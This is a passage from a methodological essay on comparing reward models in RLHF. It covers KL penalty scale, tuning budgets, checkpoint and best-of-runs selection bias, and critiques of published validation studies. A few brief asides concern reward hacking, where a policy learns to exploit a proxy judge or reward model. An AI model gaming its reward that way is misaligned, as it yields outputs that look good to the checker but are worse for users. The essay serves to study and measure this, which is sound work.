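A mismatch in scale can make training much less effective. *SuperHF* (2023) reports the reward at the end of RLHF training for ten values of β, with the other settings fixed. The reward was −2.86 at β = 0, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. Nearly all of the improvement came between 0.1 and 0.2. At a shared β of 0.2, a second reward model with the same rankings but twice the scale would train its policy roughly as the first one did at 0.1. The fixed settings came from the study's best run, so they probably favored values of β close to the one used in that run.

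Shifting the scores is not enough, because it leaves their spread unchanged. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) set the average score of human demonstrations to zero, which makes scores easier to compare between runs. The researchers still chose β by hand, mostly using 0.02, to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable.

Other settings can also depend on the units of the scores in ways that are easy to miss. When a response ran past the length limit, Ivison and colleagues replaced its score with a large negative number such as −10. That is a severe penalty for a reward model whose scores mostly lie between −2 and 2, but if scores range from −20 to 20, many complete responses score even lower. If the researcher normalizes the scores before assigning −10, the penalty is ten standard deviations below the mean for every reward model.

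### What normalization leaves in place

Equal scales do not ensure that two reward models share the same best learning rate, batch size or training length.

With Adam, the learning rate mainly sets how far the policy moves at each step. A reward model that gives a noisy signal may need smaller steps, so that random errors cancel before the policy has moved far. There is little direct evidence for this. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* swept learning rates separately for each model size, and *SALSA* (2024) used 2 × 10⁻⁶ for two 7B models and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for a 2B one. But the trained models differed in size or family in both papers, so these choices don't show how much the best learning rate depends on the reward model alone.

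The best batch size can differ between reward models, whatever the scale of their scores. A reward model that separates responses on only half of the prompts needs a batch of 128 to get as many useful prompts as another gets from 64. Batch size also matters for other reasons. When Ivison and colleagues sampled responses for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 and kept the number of updates the same, training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the policy's average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. They attribute the drop to training on responses from a slightly outdated policy. The drop of 0.6 points is as large as their best reward model's lead over the 13B UltraFeedback one.

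The best training length can differ between reward models because the gold reward peaks at different times. Ivison and colleagues used one pass over the prompts with all four reward models, after pilot runs in which longer training brought no improvement and sometimes made the policy collapse.

### Which reward models benefit from shared settings

Shared settings tend to favor reward models like those used to find them, and this may have happened in the PPO runs in RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues took β = 0.05 from Ivison and colleagues, and as a check also tried 0.0325, which Ivison and colleagues had used for their 70B reward models. Both values came from experiments with reward models built on Tulu 2, not on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model of the reward models that performed badly.

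The direction of this bias can help interpret a result. Brown and colleagues tested their new algorithm with default settings that earlier work had optimized for PPO. It reached about the same final reward as PPO, and they expect it to improve with its own tuning. If a new method ties with an established one under the established method's settings, it probably would not lose after both had been tuned. A loss under those settings is ambiguous, because the settings could be responsible.

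A researcher can also bias the comparison against the new method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which suppresses policy updates where the reward model is unreliable. The study swept β for the baseline, a variant of GRPO, to test whether it merely needed a stronger KL penalty. Higher values kept the policy closer to its starting point, but SignCert-PO still reached the highest peak gold reward. This sweep is better evidence than a comparison at one shared β.

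Shared settings can also fail suddenly when another part of the setup changes. Ivison and colleagues reused their hyperparameters to train a policy based on Llama 3 8B with a 70B reward model. The policy averaged 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts, but only 58.9 when they mixed in more mathematics and coding prompts, below its starting average of 61.3. The same change of prompts lowered the 13B policy's average by only 0.4 points. A single run cannot show whether the new prompts were unsuitable, the settings no longer worked, or the run itself went wrong.

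### What separate tuning can hide

Separate tuning removes some of this unfairness but can hide a weakness. Ivison and colleagues suggest that large reward models have the benefit of being easier to tune because they tolerate different values of β. After separate tuning, the 70B UltraFeedback model led the 13B one by only 0.6 points, but this gap doesn't show how badly the smaller model does at a poorly chosen β. A developer with the budget for only one or two runs would care more about performance at a poorly chosen β than about the 0.6 points.

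Separate tuning also takes much more compute. PPO with a 13B policy and a 13B reward model took Ivison and colleagues three days on a pod of 256 TPU v3 units. Training with four reward models at four values of β, with three seeds each, would take 48 runs, or at least 144 days on that pod, compared with 12 days for one run per reward model.

Tuning methods unequally can be worse than not tuning them at all. *SALSA* set the initial β to 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for its own method. PPO could produce gibberish at β = 0.01, and the two methods measure divergence from different reference models, so there was good reason not to use the lower value for both. But different values are fair only if the researchers put the same effort into finding each one.

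The final evaluation can also leak into the tuning. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used β = 0.02 and 0.03 because training runs with these values showed some improvement on the gold reward model. If the same gold reward model is also used for the final evaluation, the result partly reflects that selection. The search was small, so the effect may have been small too. In a comparison of reward models, this leak distorts the results most when one of them has had many more tuning trials than the others.

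The evidence favors tuning β for each reward model, even after normalization, and sharing the other settings when the budget is limited. At least one study has shown directly that the best β depends on the reward model, and trying a handful of values may be enough to find a good one. A full search over learning rate, batch size and length is harder to justify unless some runs are unstable.

### Choosing a checkpoint is also tuning

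A training run saves a policy at each checkpoint, and the researcher has to decide which to evaluate. The last checkpoint is what a developer gets by following the recipe to the end. A checkpoint at a fixed step, such as step 400, shows the result of a given amount of training. The best checkpoint shows the highest quality the run reached, but a developer can find it only with an evaluator good enough to recognize it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward model ensembles, used the last checkpoint of each RLHF run, although it chose its reward model checkpoints with a validation set.

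The choice of checkpoint can change which reward model ranks first, as it did in the late crossover that Raychev and colleagues observed. The best checkpoint also depends on the benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three passes over the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, peaked after about half a pass.

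Picking the best checkpoint on the same items used for the final score inflates that score. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this inflation in 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning. They split the test items in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34.

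Choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set avoided inflated scores but did not clearly improve results. In 60 of the mathematical runs, checkpoints chosen on validation sets of about 300 examples beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Even so, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the choice by 0.32 points. Selection may help more in policy training, where the gold reward can fall far below its peak, but choosing and scoring on the same finite set of items would inflate scores there too.

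*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) avoids the problem by splitting its data. It compared the initial model and checkpoints from steps 25 to 125 on a development set of 150 items, and chose the step-100 checkpoint before running the final test on 945 other items. It also reports results for the other checkpoints.

Choosing checkpoints on separate items is not enough when a study compares reward models. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every step and chooses the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions, as scored by the same judge that supplied the training reward. Using held-out questions keeps the test benchmarks out of the selection, but using the same judge means the selection cannot detect a policy that has learned to exploit it. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning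 of Large Language Models* (2025) needs no validation set, because it selects checkpoints by the average training reward on the hardest few percent of recent samples. In a comparison, either method would apply a different standard to each reward model and would tend to choose late checkpoints, where the proxy reward is still rising but the gold reward has begun to fall.

### How much the best of several runs adds

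Picking the best of several whole runs inflates results in the same way. Suppose the final scores of repeated runs with one reward model and one set of hyperparameters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of eight such runs is expected to score 1.42 standard deviations, or 0.57 points, above the average, even though the reward model and the settings are no better.

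| Runs to choose from | Expected gain from taking the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.71 |

The assumed standard deviation of 0.4 points is plausible but may be low. Ivison and colleagues give two averages for one setup, 62.2 and 61.7, which imply a standard deviation of about 0.35. In RewardBench 2, the two Tulu-based reward models with identical settings led to policies 0.8 points apart, which implies about 0.57, though that includes variation from training the reward models.

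The nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models in RewardBench 2 produced policies whose scores span 1.2 points. If all nine were equally good and had one run each, noise alone would produce an expected range of 1.19 points. Taking the best of eight runs for one reward model and a single run for the others would give that model an expected gain of 0.57 points, almost half of the observed span. Malik and colleagues used the best intermediate checkpoint, which yields a smaller gain because the checkpoints of one run resemble each other. If eight scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, for example, the expected gain falls to 0.40 points.

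If reward models A and B are equally good but A gets eight runs and B gets one, A's best run beats B's only run with 89% probability. Giving both eight runs lowers that probability to 50% if their runs are equally noisy. But if the standard deviation is 0.8 points for A and 0.4 for B, the best of eight runs exceeds the mean by an average of 1.14 points for A and 0.57 for B. Equal budgets therefore still favor the reward model with noisier runs, unless the researcher reruns each model's best settings with new seeds.

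Some of the gain can be real. If half of the variance comes from actual differences between the trained policies and half from measurement error, the best-scoring of eight policies is expected to be truly better than average by about 0.28 points. A developer who deploys that policy keeps this advantage, but another team that trains with the same reward model should not expect it, because it is specific to that run.

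Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained an image-editing model with several reward models and list a single set of hyperparameters, including β = 0.04. Their own reward model raised the score on one benchmark by 1.00 points, compared with 0.82 for a baseline reward model that was otherwise similar but trained without written explanations. They then repeated the training with three seeds for their own reward model only, and the gain was 0.95 ± 0.06. The best of three such runs would give a gain of about 1.00, although they do not describe the original figure as a selected result. Using the average of the repeats reduces the lead from 0.18 to 0.13 points. If runs with the baseline vary as much, 0.13 points is about 1.9 standard errors, so a single repeat of the baseline could change the conclusion.

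### A search with equal budgets

A researcher who decides to tune separately can prevent most of these problems by fixing the procedure before the first run.

1. Normalize the scores of all the reward models, then write down the hyperparameters to search, their ranges and the number of trials. Include values above and below the current defaults. If a reward model does best at the edge of a range, extend the range for all of them.
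2. Give each reward model the same number of trials, and count pilot runs. Twelve random combinations of β and learning rate cover more values of each than a grid of three by four.
3. Save checkpoints at the same steps in every run, and set a rule for choosing among them.
4. Choose the settings and the checkpoint on held-out prompts, using an evaluator that is neither the reward model being tested nor the one that will supply the final result.
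5. Train again with the chosen settings and several new seeds, without picking among these runs. Apply the chosen checkpoint step to all of them, and evaluate the policies on a third set of prompts with the final evaluator.
6. Report every trial, including runs that collapsed.

The evaluator used in step 4 should preferably come from a different model family than the final evaluator. If the two share biases, a setting that exploits one may also exploit the other, and testing on separate prompts would not reveal this.

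With six reward models, and twelve trials and five new seeds for each, this takes 102 runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points, five seeds give a 95% interval for the difference between two reward models that extends about 0.6 points either way. Reducing that to 0.3 points would take about 15 seeds per reward model. A team can save compute by searching in a setup that trains faster, such as one with the large batches that cut training time from 60 hours to 12 for Ivison and colleagues, but it would first have to check on a few cases that the same settings perform best in the full setup.

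*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is an example of full reporting. It plots reward gain against KL divergence for every run in its PPO and GRPO sweeps, lists each run's settings, and marks the runs shown in the main text. It also calculates the highest reward gain any policy could achieve in the same KL range. For one model and dataset, that limit is 2.764, and best-of-N reaches 2.722. Readers can therefore see how much each run could have improved with further tuning, at least on the reward it was trained to maximize.

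A full record of the trials also lets readers make the fixed-recipe comparison and check how sensitive each reward model is to its settings. In the partly invented table of β values above, the 13B reward model stays within one point of its best result at two of the four values, and the 70B model does so at three.

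## What published validation studies held fixed

Validation studies rarely search this thoroughly. Most train one policy per reward model with shared settings, so what their correlations mean depends on what else they held fixed.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained a policy with each of nine public reward models and had people vote on the policies' answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used four reward models to validate a benchmark of subtle errors and misleading style. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used reward models saved at different points in their own training. The table lists these studies with seven from earlier sections. Its last column gives the correlation between the static metric, usually accuracy, and the outcome. The figures for Malik and colleagues and for Ivison and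 colleagues were calculated from their published scores.

| Study | Reward models | Main differences between them | Policy | Training | Outcome measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Developer, base, data, size (7B to 340B) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of flipped labels | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PPO, best-of-N | Gold reward model | 0.64 (PPO), 0.75 (best-of-N) |
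| Liu, Yao and colleagues | 4 | Preference data | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | Math, code and safety benchmarks | 0.55 |
| Chen and colleagues | Not reported | Number of training steps | T5, three sizes | PPO | Three other reward models | Not reported |
| *R-Align* | 7 | Training method, size (8B to 32B) | Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Developer, size (1B to 20B) | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO, best-of-16 | Qwen2.5-32B judge | 0.37 (PPO), 0.26 (best-of-16), Spearman |
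| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Base, data, training settings | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Source of training pairs, variance | Pythia-2.8B | RLOO | Gold reward model | −0.28 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 4 | Data, size (13B and 70B) | Tulu 2 13B SFT | PPO | 11 benchmarks | −0.35 |
| Raychev and colleagues | 10 | Format, size (0.6B to 14B) | Qwen3, four sizes | Online DPO | Gold judge | Not reported |

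### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each of nine reward models scored all 16, and the response it scored highest became the preferred response in a training pair. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for every reward model. Frick and colleagues then trained a separate copy of that Llama model on each reward model's pairs, with identical DPO settings. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine resulting policies and three existing models.

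The policies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The initial policy scored 1,178, and each rating has a 95% interval of about ±10 points. Only the top four policies clearly improved on the initial one, so the correlation mostly shows how well a metric separates the four reward models used to train them from the other five.

With nine reward models, the reported correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. It was also selected from a search over many metrics and subject areas. The best of 20 independent metrics unrelated to the outcome would typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with nine outcomes. The metrics in this study overlap, which reduces the problem, and accuracy on human preferences did well across subjects in general.

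A single reward model can also change the correlation substantially. Average accuracy at recognizing correct answers correlates with the ratings at about 0.60, but at only 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, the reward model that produced the best policy.

Reward model size probably doesn't explain the result, although it varied almost fiftyfold. Three of the four largest reward models produced the three lowest-rated policies. The policy trained with InternLM2's 7B reward model was rated 1,204, and the one trained with the 20B version was rated 1,173.

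The choice of reward models affects the comparison between benchmarks. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the ratings, but they had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench. This selection leaves little variation in RewardBench scores, which makes it harder to predict the ratings from them. Frick and colleagues' own benchmark also had an advantage because its human preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

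### Label noise as the only planned difference

Wen and colleagues controlled more of the differences between reward models. They trained ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They kept the base model, size, prompts and PPO settings the same.

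Even so, reward scale may vary with accuracy in this design, because noisier labels lead to smaller gaps between scores. With a shared positive β, policies trained against the noisier reward models therefore face a heavier effective penalty. If the gold reward is a reward model trained on clean labels, the less accurate proxies will look worse because of this penalty as well as their lower accuracy.

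The main PPO experiment used β = 0, which avoids most of this problem. When Wen and colleagues varied β, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.48 at β = 0 to 0.67 at β = 0.05, then fell slightly to 0.63 at β = 0.1. They attribute the rise to more stable training, but differences in scale could also have caused it. Repeating the runs with normalized scores would help distinguish these explanations. Noise may also contribute, since they report 0.61 for β = 0 in their main results, not 0.48.

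Label noise may also make accuracy look more useful than it is among ordinary reward models. In another best-of-N test, Wen and colleagues compared two other sets of reward models. One set used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, all trained on the same data, and the other varied the amount of training data. Accuracy correlated much less with the best-of-N results in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar in accuracy. A developer choosing among several good reward models is also comparing models of similar accuracy.

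### How one reward model separated two metrics

*R-Align* studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Its F-Score counts a choice only if it is correct and the explanation agrees with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the correlation with the trained policy's average score was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for F-Score.

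Six of the seven reward models are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each in its original form and after two kinds of further training. The seventh is RRM-32B, from another team. Its accuracy is slightly above the middle of the group, but its F-Score is by far the lowest. The reported correlations imply that the policy trained with it averaged about 54.8, compared with 57.6 to 61.7 for the other six.

| Benchmark and metric | All seven reward models | Without RRM-32B |
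|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer3, F-Score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| PPE-Preference, accuracy | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| PPE-Preference, F-Score | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Frick and colleagues published PPE-Preference, a set of human preference pairs. Without RRM-32B, accuracy predicts outcomes fairly well on both benchmarks, and most of F-Score's lead on HelpSteer3 disappears. RRM-32B is the largest of the seven models and has a different training history, so the policy trained with it may have done badly for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

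Comparisons within one size are more informative. At 14B, training the reward model only to pick the right response lowered its F-Score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, but its policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4. At 8B, the same training raised F-Score by 0.9 points and the policy's average fell by 0.5. These changes are small enough to be noise. The evidence for F-Score at a fixed size therefore comes mostly from the two reward models that *R-Align* trained to match the reference explanations, which had the highest F-Score at each size and produced the best policies.

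### Why the most accurate reward model may not win

Chen and colleagues report that policies improved most with moderately accurate reward models. They built the reward models from Longformer, a model for long texts, to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with saved versions of the reward models that ranged in accuracy from 44% to 77%. Their aim was to find the combination of reward model and training length that gave the best policy.

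Noise alone could explain why the most accurate reward model did not train the best policy. If ten reward models are equally good and each trains one policy, the most accurate has only a 10% chance of producing the best one. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed. A stronger test would be to choose one moderately accurate reward model in advance and compare it with the most accurate one over several new training runs.

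The policies also moved different distances from their starting points. For relevance, the winning reward model for T5-small led to a lower average KL divergence than the most accurate reward model did, but for factuality and completeness it led to a higher one. Training stopped if the KL divergence passed 20, which limited how far the policies could move but didn't make the distances equal.

Reward scale is a smaller concern for the relevance and factuality tasks, because the relevance reward model could give only 0.3 or −0.3 and the factuality model only 0.5 or −0.5. For the completeness task, the settings list a single mean and standard deviation for normalizing the scores. If these applied to every saved version of the completeness reward model, versions with a narrower range of scores gave their policies a weaker signal.

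### Fewer data points than the statistics suggest

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They used each reward model to train a policy, with the same PPO data and hyperparameters for all four. Accuracy on RM-Bench correlated with policy performance at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench.

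Liu, Yao and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the first correlation, meaning that one at least this strong would occur 7% of the time if there were no relationship. That p-value fits 12 data points, the number that four reward models and three kinds of task would give. But results from the same reward model on math, code and safety are not independent. With four independent data points, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.45. They also used one form of accuracy for math and safety and another for code. They give reasons, but such choices leave more ways to arrive at a high correlation.

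*Personalized RewardBench* has a similar problem. It tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants, and it measures each model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. The paper presents this precision as evidence that the rankings are robust. But the correlation with PPO outcomes rests on only six reward models, and with so few models, a Spearman correlation of 0.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.63 to 0.91. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the 90 pairs of proxy and gold reward come from only ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent observations.

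### The training algorithm as a confounder

Frick and colleagues used DPO on labelled pairs, which depends only on the order of the scores, so differences in reward scale can't affect training. Reward variance can't affect it either, except where differences between scores are too small for the computer to represent.

A ranking of reward models from this experiment may therefore not carry over to PPO. For example, Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate, low-variance proxy would label every pair correctly in a DPO experiment and would probably lead to one of the best policies, but with RLOO its policy came fifth out of six.

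DPO on a fixed set of pairs also tests a reward model on fewer kinds of response. The initial policy wrote every response in Frick and colleagues' training data, so the reward models never scored responses from a policy that training had already changed. PPO would have exposed their errors on such responses. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may involve more overoptimization and may need different qualities in a reward model.

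Wen and colleagues show that the most useful test set can depend on the algorithm. They ranked responses by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted outcomes best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted outcomes best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses, so errors among those responses matter more.

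Reward model accuracy on math prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on math prompts in best-of-N, but only 0.15 in PPO. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, while PPO updates a single policy on all of them, so training on one subject can change the answers in another.

### The evaluator as a confounder

An evaluator can favor the policy trained with a related reward model even if it has no bias toward the policy itself. Suppose reward models A and B raise the true quality of their policies by 0.3 and 0.5 points. A also gives higher scores to long introductions, so its policy learns to write them. If the evaluator also adds 0.4 points for them, A's policy appears to gain 0.7 points and scores higher than B's.

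Using human voters avoids the bias that can arise when a judge model is related to the models it compares, but people also have preferences about style. Frick and colleagues recalculated their ratings to adjust for length and formatting. No trained policy's rating changed by more than 7 points, and the top five stayed in the same order. The correlations between the ratings and reward models' accuracy on human preferences fell slightly.

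In *Personalized RewardBench*, the judge belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the policy, but the reward models come from the Skywork and InternLM2 series. Any preference the judge has for Qwen text would probably raise all the policies' scores by similar amounts. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but this was an easy test because another language model had written one response in each pair to satisfy the user's wishes and the other to violate them. Two small policies trained with different reward models would be much harder to tell apart.

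This study's metric and outcome are more closely connected. The judge scores policies on the benchmark's own questions, using the same list of each user's wishes that shaped the benchmark's responses. The two rival benchmarks use other questions and criteria, which makes the judge's scores harder to predict from them. Testing all three on a fourth set of questions would be fairer. Wen and colleagues also used the same prompts to measure accuracy and outcomes, and the correlation for PPO weakened as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

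*R-Align* used Gemini-3-Pro to write the reference explanations for both training and testing, and to decide whether each reward model's explanation matched the reference. F-Score therefore partly measures agreement with Gemini, although the study checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators. Gemini also had the best F-Score of all the models tested on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2.

A different mix of benchmarks could also have changed both the ranking of the policies and the correlations. The best policy in *R-Align* gained 19.8 points on WildBench, 33.7 on Arena-Hard-v2 and 12.8 on MultiChallenge, three tests of general conversation, but lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points on each of the five tests of math, science, coding and instruction following.

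Chen and colleagues evaluated policies with separate reward models, which had accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. The most accurate reward models used in training reached about 69%, 77% and 70%. The evaluators were barely more accurate than the best reward models being tested, so small differences between policies may come from the evaluators' mistakes.

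### Common and rare controls

Seven of the ten studies allow a closer comparison of their training controls.

| Study | Score normalization | KL control | Settings and checkpoint | Runs per reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Not needed, order only | β = 0.1 | Shared settings | One policy each |
| Wen and colleagues | Not reported | β = 0, other values tested | Shared settings | Seeds not reported |
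| Chen and colleagues | Whitening, fixed reward values for two tasks | β = 0.3, stop above 20 | Settings from earlier work, best result over training | One seed |
| Malik and colleagues | Not reported | β = 0.05, lower value tested for mismatched reward models | Shared settings, best checkpoint | One result each |
| Razin and colleagues | Fixed mean and standard deviation | β = 0.05 | Shared settings | Three |
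| Ivison and colleagues | None | β chosen by reward model size | Pilot runs, one pass over the prompts | One result each |
| Raychev and colleagues | Not needed, verdicts only | β = 0.02 | Shared settings, peak and best five snapshots | One |

All ten studies keep the initial policy and training algorithm fixed within each comparison. Fewer control reward model size, and five of the ten compare reward models of clearly different sizes.

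Of the seven studies in the second table, all but Ivison and colleagues' use the same β for every reward model in their main comparison. Two studies normalize the scores, two use only their order, and three report no normalization.

Of the seven studies, only Razin and colleagues report several training runs with each reward model. None gives every reward model its own hyperparameter search with an equal budget, and none compares trained policies at a matched KL divergence.
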